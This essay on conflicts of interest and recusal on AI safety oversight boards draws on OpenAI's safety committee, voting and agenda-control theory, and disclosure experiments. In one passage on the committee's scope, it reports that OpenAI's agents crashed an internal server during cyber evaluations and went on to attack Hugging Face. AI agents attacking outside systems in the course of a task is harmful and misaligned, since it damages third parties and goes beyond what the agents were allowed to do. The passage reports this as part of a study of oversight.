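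If the board treated all of these decisions as conflicts, she would have nothing left to do. It could instead sort them by how easy it is to tell which developer gains. The list of models to test plainly concerns A if A's model is on it or might be, so she should stay out of that decision. The office rent doesn't concern A. The split between biology and malicious software falls in between, and the board might let the staff propose it and ask her to leave if the proposal would clearly favour A.

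### When every decision concerns the employer

Some oversight bodies deal with only one developer. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make safety recommendations across the company's projects. OpenAI (2024) named the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, to lead it. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, which cites TechCrunch, the members also included the chief scientist and the heads of several safety and security teams.

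Case-by-case recusal could not have worked on this committee, because Altman and the staff would have had to withdraw from every agenda item, leaving three directors. Under the OECD guidelines, case-by-case recusal is inappropriate for this kind of continuing conflict.

OpenAI instead changed the membership of its safety committee. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the new committee of September 2024, and that its other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. None of them worked for OpenAI. The new committee could also delay launches, while its predecessor could only make recommendations.

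In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
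- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must serve on its board alone.

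The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching terms. Unlike recusal, the condition about the mission lets directors stay and vote but requires them to ignore one of their reasons. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether they had done so.

The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. Removing employees had dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remained. The group pointed out in September 2026 that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter still sat on the company's board. Two new directors of both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are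 OpenAI customers.

The group's complaint about scope is more serious, because even a committee with no employees on it can do little about decisions that are not referred to it. OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee has a right to approve. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days after its agents had crashed an internal server, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. That November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

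### Paul Christiano's recusal

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation and is not an OpenAI employee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment therefore appears to meet the condition that a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. The announcement names Kolter as the committee's chair but lists no other members, so it does not confirm whether D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remain.

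Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies to his government work, so he can take a full part in the Foundation's decisions about OpenAI's models, as it appointed him to do.

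The first half of the recusal is what one would expect under section 208, because the law attributes the Foundation's financial interests to its directors and the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI's business. The second half is wider, because it covers the models of Anthropic, Google and every other developer. The footnote gives no reason for this. One advantage is that the Center doesn't have to work out whether a bad result for each rival's model would directly and predictably help OpenAI. Another is that it keeps him away from rivals' confidential test results, at least those from the evaluations themselves.

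The footnote is less clear about general rules. A federal standard for testing dangerous abilities would affect OpenAI and its competitors, but it is not obviously an "OpenAI-related" matter, and writing a standard is not the same as carrying out an evaluation. Depending on how the Center reads the footnote, Christiano could be excluded from such work or free to lead it.

### The cost of a wider boundary

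Christiano's recusal is so wide that the Center must now evaluate frontier models without him. These evaluations were part of his work there and are one of the things he knows best. He can still advise on other subjects.

The evaluator's board would face a similar loss. It might take twenty decisions in a year: two about A's models, five about other developers' models, three about test methods and pass marks, and ten about budget, hiring and priorities. If only A's models count as a conflict, A's employee can take part in eighteen. If rivals' models also count, she can take part in thirteen, and if test methods and pass marks count too, she is left with the ten on budget, hiring and priorities. Someone who builds AI models mostly has the least to add to those. The board presumably wanted her for her knowledge of how models behave under testing, and she would miss nearly every decision that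 calls for it.

The board can get some of that knowledge without giving her a vote. The staff could send her a draft test method and ask her to list its technical faults in writing, before anyone discusses the pass mark and without showing her any developer's results. The other members could then check her points with an engineer from another organisation. A would still have some influence over the method, but the board could see what she had proposed and judge whether it suited A. The case for consulting her on verdicts about B's model is much weaker, because the board can find other people who understand testing and do not work for B's main competitor.

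## What changes when the employee does not vote?

Taking away the employee's vote may make no difference. Suppose all nine members of the evaluator's board attend, and someone moves to publish the finding that A's model failed. A motion normally passes if more than half of the votes cast are in favour. If A's employee votes no, the motion needs five of the nine votes, all from the other eight members. If she withdraws, it still needs five of those eight members' votes.

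Her withdrawal does matter if the motion is to clear the model. If she voted yes, the motion would need only four of the other eight members, but without her vote it needs five of them. On this board, recusal makes it harder to clear A's model but no easier to publish a failure.

### Majorities and empty chairs

Some boards require a majority of all members instead of a majority of the votes cast. The table shows how many of the other members must support each motion under the two rules. It assumes that everyone else attends and votes, and that the employee would vote the way A wants.

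| Board and motion | She votes | She withdraws: majority of votes cast | She withdraws: majority of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine members, publish the failure | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Nine members, clear the model | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Eight members, publish the failure | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Eight members, clear the model | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

When only the votes cast count, the results for the eight-member board are the reverse of those for the nine-member one. Recusing an opponent of publication lowers the votes needed from five of the other seven members to four, while recusing a supporter of clearing the model makes no difference. So the effect of recusal can depend on whether the board has an odd or even number of seats, which probably nobody considered when writing the conflict policy.

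When a motion needs a majority of all members, an absent member has the same effect as one who votes no. On the eight-member board, publication still needs five votes after the employee withdraws, and only seven members remain to cast them. If she had never joined, the board would have had seven members and publication would have needed four votes. If exactly four members want to publish, the motion therefore fails, and her recusal has not removed her effect on the outcome.

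Illness and holidays add to the problem. If two of the larger board's other eight members are away, the remaining six can pass a decision with four votes if the rule is a majority of votes cast, but they need five if it is a majority of all members.

### Ties, quorum and defaults

A nine-member board cannot tie if every member votes yes or no. If the employee withdraws, the other eight can split four to four, and a tied motion normally fails. On some boards, the chair has a second vote to break ties.

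If the employee's recusal leaves the board tied and no rule breaks the tie, the result depends on the default, meaning what happens if the board decides nothing. Suppose the evaluator publishes a finding only when the board approves it. If four members vote to publish and four vote against, the finding stays unpublished. Now suppose the evaluator publishes every finding after thirty days unless the board votes to stop it. If the same eight members split the same way, the motion to stop publication fails and the evaluator publishes the finding.

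Publication needs the support of five of the eight members if the default is not to publish, and four if the default is to publish. Changing the default is therefore worth as much to A as changing one member's mind, and it matters more on this board than the employee's vote against publication, which made no difference. The drawbacks of a default of publishing are that it gives the staff more power and lets a weak finding through if the board is evenly divided.

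The default can apply without any vote if the board lacks a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. Suppose the evaluator's quorum is six and a recused member doesn't count towards it. If three members are away and A's employee withdraws, only five remain and the board cannot decide. A colleague who opposed publication could cause this deliberately by not attending.

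The risk of losing a quorum grows with the number of employee members. The Partnership on AI's board has 17 members, six of them known to be employed by developers. If its quorum were nine and those six withdrew from a matter affecting all developers, three absences among the other eleven would be enough to stop a decision. A lower quorum would solve this, but it would let very few people decide, since with a quorum of five, three votes could be enough.

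### The order of the votes

The eight remaining members may also have more than two options. Suppose they are considering full publication (F), publication with some passages redacted (R) and delay (D), and disagree as follows:

- Three members rank them F, R, D. They want readers to have the finding quickly and as completely as possible.
- Three rank them R, D, F. They worry that the full report would help criminals, and would rather wait for A to fix the model than publish everything now.
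- Two rank them D, F, R. They want to hear from A first, and think a redacted report would mislead people.

If the board compares the options in pairs, F beats R by five votes to three, R beats D by six to two, and D beats F by five to three. Every option loses to one of the others, which political scientists call a cycle. This can occur even when each member's own ranking is consistent. Miller points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that any two majorities in a group must overlap, but there may be no single majority that agrees on everything. Here only two members belong to both the majority that prefers F to R and the majority that prefers D to F.

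The board might hold two votes, first between two of the options and then between the winner and the third option. The table gives the result for each order. In the third column, members vote for whichever of the two options they like better. In the fourth, they look ahead to the result of the second vote.

| First vote | Second vote | Members vote for the option they prefer | Members look ahead |
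|---|---|---|---|
| F against R | Winner against D | D | R |
| R against D | Winner against F | F | D |
| D against F | Winner against R | R | F |

Each order produces a different winner. If members don't look ahead, the option that joins last always wins, so someone who wanted delay would have the board choose between F and R first. If members do look ahead, that order produces R instead. The three members who like F best can see that it would lose to D, their last choice, so they vote for R in the first round, and R then beats D. Starting with R against D would now lead to delay. In both cases one of the orders gives A's employee what she wants, but which one depends on whether members look ahead.

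Her vote, by contrast, would not help her here. Suppose she ranks the options D, R, F and takes part. F would still beat R by five to four, and R would still beat D, and D beat F, by six to three each. Her vote changes none of the three winners, so a board that took it away but let her choose the order would have removed the less valuable of her two powers.

Many disagreements do not produce a cycle. If the two members who want delay ranked redaction second instead of last, R would beat both F and D, and nobody could change the result by choosing the order of the votes. The person who drafted the list of options could still change it by leaving out redaction, because the board would then choose between F and D, and D would win by five to three.

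### Take it or leave it

A proposer may need only one motion to influence the outcome if the others cannot amend it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a committee that proposes a public budget to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The committee wants to spend as much as possible, and the worse the fallback is for the voters, the more spending it can get them to accept.

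The model works in the opposite direction for a safety threshold, because a developer's employee would usually prefer a lenient rule and gains most when the fallback is very strict. Suppose the evaluator rates thresholds from 0 (extremely lenient) to 100 (extremely strict). The eight disinterested members' ideal thresholds are 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and each member prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. The present threshold of 90 is too strict for all of them, but it stays in force if they reject a new one.

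A's employee drafts a motion to set the new threshold at 11, then leaves the room before the vote. Two members want 50, and they vote yes because 11 is 39 points from 50 while the alternative, 90, is 40 points away. The three who want a threshold below 50 also vote yes, and the motion passes five to three. The members never vote on 50, although six of the eight would have preferred it to 11.

The employee's power in this example comes almost entirely from the fallback, the threshold that applies if her proposal is rejected. With a fallback of 70, the lowest whole-number threshold she could get approved would be 31. With a fallback of 60 it would be 41, and with a fallback of 50 she could not lower the threshold at all. If the present threshold were 30, she would do best to propose nothing, since most of the others would want to raise it.

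When they published their model, Romer and Rosenthal were preparing to test it on school budgets in Oregon. School districts there could raise tax without voters' approval only up to a limit, which was based on their 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low base in 1916 should later spend more, because their voters are left with less school funding if they reject a budget. Romer and Rosenthal also drew the odd-looking conclusion that most voters may be better off if a committee can impose some tax without their consent, since it can then no longer threaten them with having no schools.

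The model assumes a single vote, a proposer who knows what everyone wants, and voters who don't bargain with each other. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. For a board of nine, the least realistic assumption is that nobody can suggest an alternative. If any member could move to replace 11 with 50, the amendment would pass by six to two, and the employee would have gained nothing by writing the draft.

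Amending a technical document is harder than amending a number, though. A draft threshold might include thirty pages of test conditions, and members who first see it on the morning of the vote may not know which sentence makes it lenient. They could send it back for redrafting, but the current threshold, which they also dislike, would then stay in force for another month or two.

### How far can an agenda lead?

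A board often has to settle several things at once, such as how strict a threshold should be and how many days' notice a developer gets before publication. Each combination of the two is a point on a graph, with strictness on one axis and notice on the other. Each member has a favourite point and prefers points closer to it. If strictness were the only issue, the middle member's favourite would win a majority vote against any alternative. With two issues, there is almost never a point that would.

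The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that when no point is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point on the map to any other. A person who controlled the agenda could therefore move from the present policy to her own favourite, however extreme, with a majority approving every step. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. The chain can end at a policy that every member likes less than some available alternative.

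The theorem gives the agenda-setter a lot of help. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what she needs:

- She knows every member's preferences.
- Members vote for whatever is better at each step, without looking ahead or colluding, even if the improvement is tiny.
- She can put the present policy first, and not last, in the order of voting.
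- She can make as many proposals as she likes, as far apart as she likes.

Even with all this, Feld and colleagues find that leading a group away from the centre of its members' views typically takes an impractically long agenda or proposals that jump wildly back and forth. The more evenly the members' views balance around one central point, the harder this is. Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America also normally puts the present policy to the vote last. The final vote is then between the present policy and one alternative, so the agenda-setter can do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

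More sophisticated voters do not necessarily protect against a proposer who controls the agenda. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models legislators who look ahead and a proposer who can respond to each vote with a new proposal. The proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial policy was, even though she cannot commit in advance to what she will propose later. The result depends on a condition about preferences, which the paper shows is met when voters choose a point on a map like the one above or divide up money.

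In research that Feld and colleagues cite, the agenda setter has less power when she must announce the full agenda before voting begins. If members then look ahead, she cannot reach some outcomes. The difference seems to be largely that the proposer in the 2023 model can keep adapting. A proposer would have little room to adapt on an evaluator's board that holds two or three votes in an afternoon, so these theorems are a poor guide to what one employee could achieve there. They are still a good reason not to make the employee the only person who can put proposals to the board.

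### The flying club

Some of the best-known evidence on agendas comes from a large flying club to which Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged. The members voted on how many aircraft the club should have, and of what kinds. They followed an agenda designed to lead to the fleet that one member liked best, and none of the other members knew this.

A single meeting could not show whether the agenda had worked, because the club might have chosen that member's favourite fleet under any agenda. It is just as hard to tell from one decision whether a recusal was effective, since the oversight body might have decided the same way without it.

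In a laboratory, experimenters can give people known preferences by paying them different amounts for different outcomes, then see whether groups with the same preferences decide differently under different agendas. The club's decision prompted Levine and Plott to run committee experiments, which they reported in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977). In their second article, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that "within a range of circumstances" it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

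They did not know how wide that range was, or exactly why the agenda had so much influence. The experiments therefore support the claim that an agenda can decide an outcome, but do not show how often it does so on real boards. The flying club was also probably easier to steer than the evaluator's board, because it was large and its members had no particular reason to suspect anyone. Eight people who know their colleague works for A would be more likely to ask why she wants one vote before another.

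Members who notice manipulation may also retaliate. *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2010) studied laboratory committees that voted on a series of separate bills. Members could return favours by supporting each other's bills, which gave the chair extra opportunities to manipulate the agenda. But members who returned favours could also punish a chair who manipulated them. An employee who expects to work with the same eight people for years therefore has some reason to be careful about manipulating them.

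### What the employee can still control

An employee who is recused only from voting keeps any agenda powers she has through other roles on the board. The chair normally has the most. If A's employee is the chair, she may decide whether the finding reaches the board this month, which motion comes first and whether there is time for amendments. If she hands the meeting to the vice-chair only when the item comes up, the board is still following the agenda she wrote the week before.

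A seat on a committee can matter almost as much. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* describes how groups often narrow many options to a few before they vote, through committee reports, common consent or the chair's discretion. If the employee sits on the committee that reviews draft findings, she could help to rule out publishing a redacted version before the full board sees that option. Her influence depends on what the committee handles. A fundraising committee, for example, would have little say over the wording of a finding.

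Drafting gives the employee the agenda-setting power in Romer and Rosenthal's model if the board tends to accept or reject documents as they stand. She may also be able to change when the board considers an item without a motion. Suppose A plans to release its model on 1 June, and the board meets in May and July. If she gets the item moved to July because the May agenda is full, A can sell the model for a month before anyone reads that it failed. She would still have abstained from the July vote, as the minutes would record.

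Most employee members probably have none of these roles. A lone member can ask for an item or suggest an order, but the chair can refuse and other members can propose something else. The theorems all concern a person with sole control of the agenda, and Feld and colleagues note that the limits they found apply even more strongly where several people share control. An ordinary member who gives up her vote probably cannot do much through the agenda if the board has an independent chair and allows free amendments.

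The employee may still have some influence by suggesting the order of decisions when nobody else cares about procedure. In the cycle above, settling whether to redact before deciding about timing leads to delay if members do not look ahead, yet proposing that order sounds like a helpful way to organise a meeting. The board could not easily settle an argument about the order by voting, because each order leads to a different result and the members' preferences about the results form a cycle, so someone has to choose. If she has given up only her vote, she can still be in the room to suggest an order, whether or not she can persuade anyone that A's model is safe.

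An ordinary member also helps choose the people who control the agenda. The board might elect its chair in January, when no finding about A is pending and nobody sees a conflict. If the other eight split evenly between two candidates, the employee's vote decides who draws up the agenda in March.

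## Can a recused member still persuade colleagues?

A recused member can still persuade colleagues, because leaving the room for one item does not undo what she told them earlier or stop them from caring what she thinks. Suppose an employee of developer A leaves the room in May when the board discusses a finding on A's model. She may have explained the test results to the evaluator's staff in April, using information that only A has. She may have told colleagues in January, before there was any finding, that the threshold was unrealistic. Her colleagues may also go easy on A because they will see her again in June. If employees of developers B and C also sit on the board, all three could be lenient towards each other's models, even if each leaves the room when her own employer's model comes up.

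### Who really decides?

Suppose A's model stops halfway through 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The model may lack the skill, the evaluator's staff may have given it a faulty tool, or A may have added a filter that a determined user could remove. A's engineers can probably tell which is the cause. If the eight voting members can't, they are likely to accept A's explanation, even though only they have the right to decide.

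In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, a principal (such as a board) can overrule an agent (such as a manager), but each has to make an effort to learn what the options are worth. A principal who learns this picks the option she likes best. If only the agent learns it, he recommends his own favourite, and the principal approves it for fear of picking something worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

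Suppose the evaluator's staff have a 20% chance of working out for themselves why the model gave up, and A's engineers have a 90% chance. The board then really decides in 20% of cases, A's engineers decide in 72% (90% of the other 80%), and nobody knows enough in the remaining 8%. Recusing A's employee would not change these percentages if the board kept relying on A's engineers. But if the evaluator hired better staff, and their chance rose to 60%, A's engineers would decide in only 36% of cases.

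The board may still be right to listen to A. If the best decision is worth 100 points to the board and A's favourite is worth 50 on average, the board can expect 56 points with A's help (20 from the cases it understands and 36 from the others). Without A's help, it can expect only 20. The 50 depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, which is how far the agent's favourite also suits the principal. A and the board may want much the same thing when a tool is faulty, but different things when A's filter is easy to remove.

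Aghion and Tirole find that agents gain real authority when the principal has too much to supervise or must decide quickly. They also tend to gain it when several principals share the benefit of checking, because each may leave the work to the others. For example, company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it as it stands. Part-time members of an evaluator's board who receive a long technical report five days before A's launch are in a similar position.

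The agent may also hold back information that would help the principal investigate. In the model, he shares it only if he expects to gain more from a well-informed principal's choice than from steering an uninformed one. The board would therefore get the least help from A where their interests differ most.

The model assumes that an uninformed principal would rather accept the agent's favourite than do nothing. An evaluator's board could instead keep the staff's original finding until A produced evidence that the staff could check. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge a similar exception, in which the principal refuses to approve any option until the agent has shown that it isn't one of the harmful ones.

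### What can an interested expert credibly say?

Sometimes the board cannot check what A's employee tells it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows the truth and a listener who must act on the expert's word. The expert wants a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the listener, and faces no penalty for lying. The paper shows that the expert will, in effect, report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

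Suppose the evaluator gives each model a safety rating from 0 (extremely dangerous) to 1 (harmless). A's employee knows the true value, and the board knows only that every value is equally likely. The board wants the rating to match the true value, while she wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the board believed whatever exact figure she gave, she would add 0.1 to the true value. The board would expect this and subtract 0.1, so she would add 0.2, and so on. The board therefore can't rely on any exact figure she gives.

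She can still credibly say whether the truth is above or below some cut-off c, provided that she has no reason to lie about it. The board then picks the middle of the range she indicates, which is c/2 for "below" and (1 + c)/2 for "above". When the truth is exactly c, she would like a rating of c + 0.1. She must find the two ratings equally attractive at that point, so c + 0.1 must lie halfway between them, which happens only when c is 0.3.

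The two possible ratings are 0.15 and 0.65. If the truth is 0.25, she would like a rating of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she admits that the model is in the lower range. If the truth is 0.35, she would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she truthfully says "above". For a bias of b, the cut-off is ½ − 2b. The table shows the most she can convey at each level of bias.

| Her bias | The ranges she can distinguish | The board's ratings |
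|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every value | The truth |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 | 0.05 or 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.5 |

An employee's bad news about her employer's model is more precise than her good news. With a bias of 0.1, her colleagues can place the truth within a range of 0.3 if she reports "below", but only within a range of 0.7 if she reports "above". She is therefore worth listening to when she admits that the model is dangerous, but her colleagues learn much less from her reassurance.

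If the board knows her bias, she can't raise the ratings on average. With a bias of 0.1, they average 0.5, just as they would if she said nothing. Her comments also make the ratings more accurate, reducing their average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. Her recusal from the vote would still fail the counterfactual test of effectiveness, since she changes individual ratings, but the board would make better decisions.

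She does better if the board underestimates her bias. Suppose it thinks she wants the rating to be 0.1 too high, but she really wants it 0.3 too high, perhaps because she owns shares that nobody has asked about. She will say "above 0.3" whenever the truth is above 0.1. The board will then give a rating of 0.65 instead of 0.15 to the one model in five whose true value lies between 0.1 and 0.3, which raises the average rating from 0.5 to 0.6. If the board thought she was neutral, it would believe her, and she could usually get the rating she wanted.

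In a doctoral dissertation on disclosing conflicts of interest, Cain points out that Sobel and Crawford did not examine listeners who don't fully know the expert's incentives. Board members are usually in that position. They know their colleague works for A, but may not know how many shares she holds or whether her promotion depends on the launch.

A's employee has different options when the board can check her evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. She might hand over complete records of six internal tests that went well and leave out four that went badly. If the board knows that A ran ten tests, it can ask for the other records or assume those tests went badly. Otherwise, the six records could badly mislead it, even though they are genuine.

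### Does it help to declare the conflict?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies meant to reduce harm from conflicts of interest include disclosure. Experiments suggest that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that listeners discounted biased advice too little, and that advisers gave more biased advice when listeners knew about the conflict.

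Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, which involved 147 students. Some of them estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the estimate was high. Some of the estimators paired with those other advisers also saw a note in large type explaining how the adviser earned money.

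The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested an average of $16.48. Advisers with a conflict suggested $20.16 when it was secret and $24.16 when the note disclosed it. Their suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by more than $7 with it. When estimators knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice by less than an extra $2.50, although it had risen by $4. Their estimates were significantly less accurate with disclosure. They were also higher on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

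Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and tried to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which Cain and colleagues call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments. A's employee might react similarly if the board let her declare her job and then argue against publication. Having been open about her job, she could feel entitled to put A's case as strongly as possible.

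Later work has not settled how general the effect is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. An evaluator that depends on A for facts about A's model can't rely on such competition, because it has no other supplier. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find benefits from disclosure, but argue that those experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A's employee may sincerely believe that A's model is safe, which makes her bias harder for colleagues to detect.

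### Persuasion before the item opens

A recusal often begins when the item reaches the agenda, and by then members may already have made up their minds. Discussion can change members' opinions, which calculations of majorities treat as fixed. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups, some with common interests and others with conflicting ones, decide by simple majority, by two-thirds majority or unanimously. Without discussion, the voting rule significantly affected the outcome. Discussion greatly reduced this effect and led to more efficient decisions under all three rules.

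Goeree and Yariv also found that members consistently revealed their private information in their messages, and that the messages predicted the group's choice well. An employee might therefore lose less influence by giving up her vote than by giving up her chance to talk. However, the experiments compared groups that could talk with groups that couldn't, so they don't measure how much influence one member would have if she could talk but not vote.

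An early remark can also influence people who have reason to distrust it. Cain's dissertation mentions an experiment, not yet written up at the time, in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the person who supplied the figure wanted to push their answer up or down. The students' answers moved toward the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference.

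Suppose A's employee mentions in January that a reasonable evaluator would let a model help with twenty dangerous requests out of 100. When the staff propose a limit of five in April, colleagues who have had twenty in mind for three months may find it harsh, and they may not even remember who suggested twenty. Her absence in May would not undo that influence.

Private conversations also let her tailor her arguments to each colleague. Aghion and Tirole note that an agent with several principals may be able to play them off against each other. She could warn one colleague that the full report would help criminals, and tell another that a redacted one would mislead readers. Both arguments may be true, and both make delay look better. In an open meeting, somebody might notice that she had argued against publishing either version.

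### Colleagues who know what she wants

Members may favour a recused colleague's employer without hearing any argument, because they know what she would like and expect her to be disappointed if they decide otherwise. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, ran six experiments on a similar kind of pressure. A "chooser" picked one of two lotteries after a stranger, the "adviser", recommended one. Almost everyone in pilot tests preferred lottery A, but in most cases the adviser won a prize only if the chooser picked lottery B.

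The first experiment had 120 pairs of advisers and choosers, including 27 in which the adviser had no conflict. Choosers who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but followed it more often. They felt uncomfortable turning it down and felt pressure to help the adviser. The table shows how many choosers picked the worse lottery in this and three other experiments.

| Situation | Conflict kept secret | Adviser discloses it |
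|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 42% | 76% |
| More valuable prizes | 30% | 75% |
| Adviser knows more about the prizes | 55% | 82% |
| Chooser decides after the adviser has left | 12% | 42% |

The last row is the most relevant to recusal. When choosers in the same experiment had to decide in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict, 71% picked the worse lottery. The figure fell to 41% when they could change their minds after the adviser left. The adviser's departure thus removed much of the pressure. But 42% of those who made their only choice in private still picked the worse lottery after a disclosure, compared with 12% of those who had not heard about the conflict.

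Who disclosed the conflict also mattered. In an experiment with 126 pairs, 77% of advisees picked the worse lottery when the adviser told them about the conflict. When the experimenters told them instead, 60% picked it if the adviser knew they had been told, and 43% if the adviser did not. Trust in the advice was about the same in all three groups. Sah and colleagues conclude that people comply partly to avoid seeming unhelpful to an adviser who knows they are aware of the conflict.

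On the evaluator's board, the secretary could announce the conflict so that A's employee doesn't have to, and members could vote by secret ballot after she leaves. She will eventually see whether the evaluator publishes the finding, but she won't know how each member voted. The secret ballot gives little protection if the result she dislikes requires all eight votes, or if a colleague tells her what happened.

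The lottery experiments don't quite match a full recusal, because every chooser received a recommendation, while a member who has said nothing about the finding has given her colleagues no advice to reject. They know where she works, so they could still guess which decision she wants, and a colleague who hopes to work at A one day may act on that guess without being prompted.

### Favours between rivals

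Suppose the board has one employee each from developers A, B and C, plus six other members. A's employee withdraws from the verdict on A's model, so eight people vote and the model needs five votes to pass. If the employees of B and C both vote to clear it, only three of the other six need to agree. A's employee can vote to clear B's and C's models in return. If all three withdrew from every verdict on a developer's model, clearing it would take four of the other six.

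Employees of different developers can trade lenient votes without an explicit deal. Each may notice that the others were lenient when she was recused, and expect them to remember how she votes on their organisations' models. If three employees did this, the minutes would show three proper recusals, and each vote would look reasonable on its own. Fischbacher and Schudy's laboratory experiments, in which committee members could support each other's bills, suggest that people do return such favours.

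Rivalry, however, gives the three developers' employees a reason not to help each other. If the employees of B and C wanted A's model to fail, clearing it would take the votes of five of the six other members. The employees have more reason to cooperate on matters that affect all three developers in the same way, such as how much notice the evaluator gives before publishing. They also have more reason to trade favours if they expect to serve together for years, since each may later need a favour back.

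### From the laboratory to the boardroom

Most of the people in these experiments were strangers with small sums at stake. In the coin-jar study, they didn't know each other's identities, and the experimenters shuffled the advice between rounds. Estimators found out the true values in the last three rounds and did no better, but they couldn't have learned to distrust a particular adviser, as board members can. If A's employee says in May that a fault is harmless and criminals exploit it in July, her colleagues will probably be more careful with her next reassurance.

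Long acquaintance could also make her harder to refuse. Sah and colleagues expect the pressure to comply to be stronger in a continuing relationship, though they also cite experiments in which reputation and repeated dealings reduced the bias in advice. On the same board, she might exaggerate less to keep her credibility, while her colleagues defer to her more because they like her. The experiments therefore give good reason to take these pressures seriously, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often a board would yield to them.

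Some evidence also suggests that groups can resist a member with unusual preferences. *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups* (2018) reports experiments with unrestricted discussion in which the median member, whose preference was in the middle of the group's, had a significant effect on the decision. If that holds on the evaluator's board, an employee whose preference is far from the middle may have trouble changing the board's decision unless she persuades the members in the middle.

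Colleagues can be too resistant to persuasion. Myers (2012) argues in *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation* that people's ability to share information depends on whether their interest in the outcome puts them in the majority or the minority. A's employee might correctly say that the staff tested an outdated version of the model, and the others might ignore her because they would expect her to say so even if it were false. Her motive matters much less if the claim is easy to verify. The staff could look up the version number in a minute and, if she was right, rerun the test before the board published a false result.

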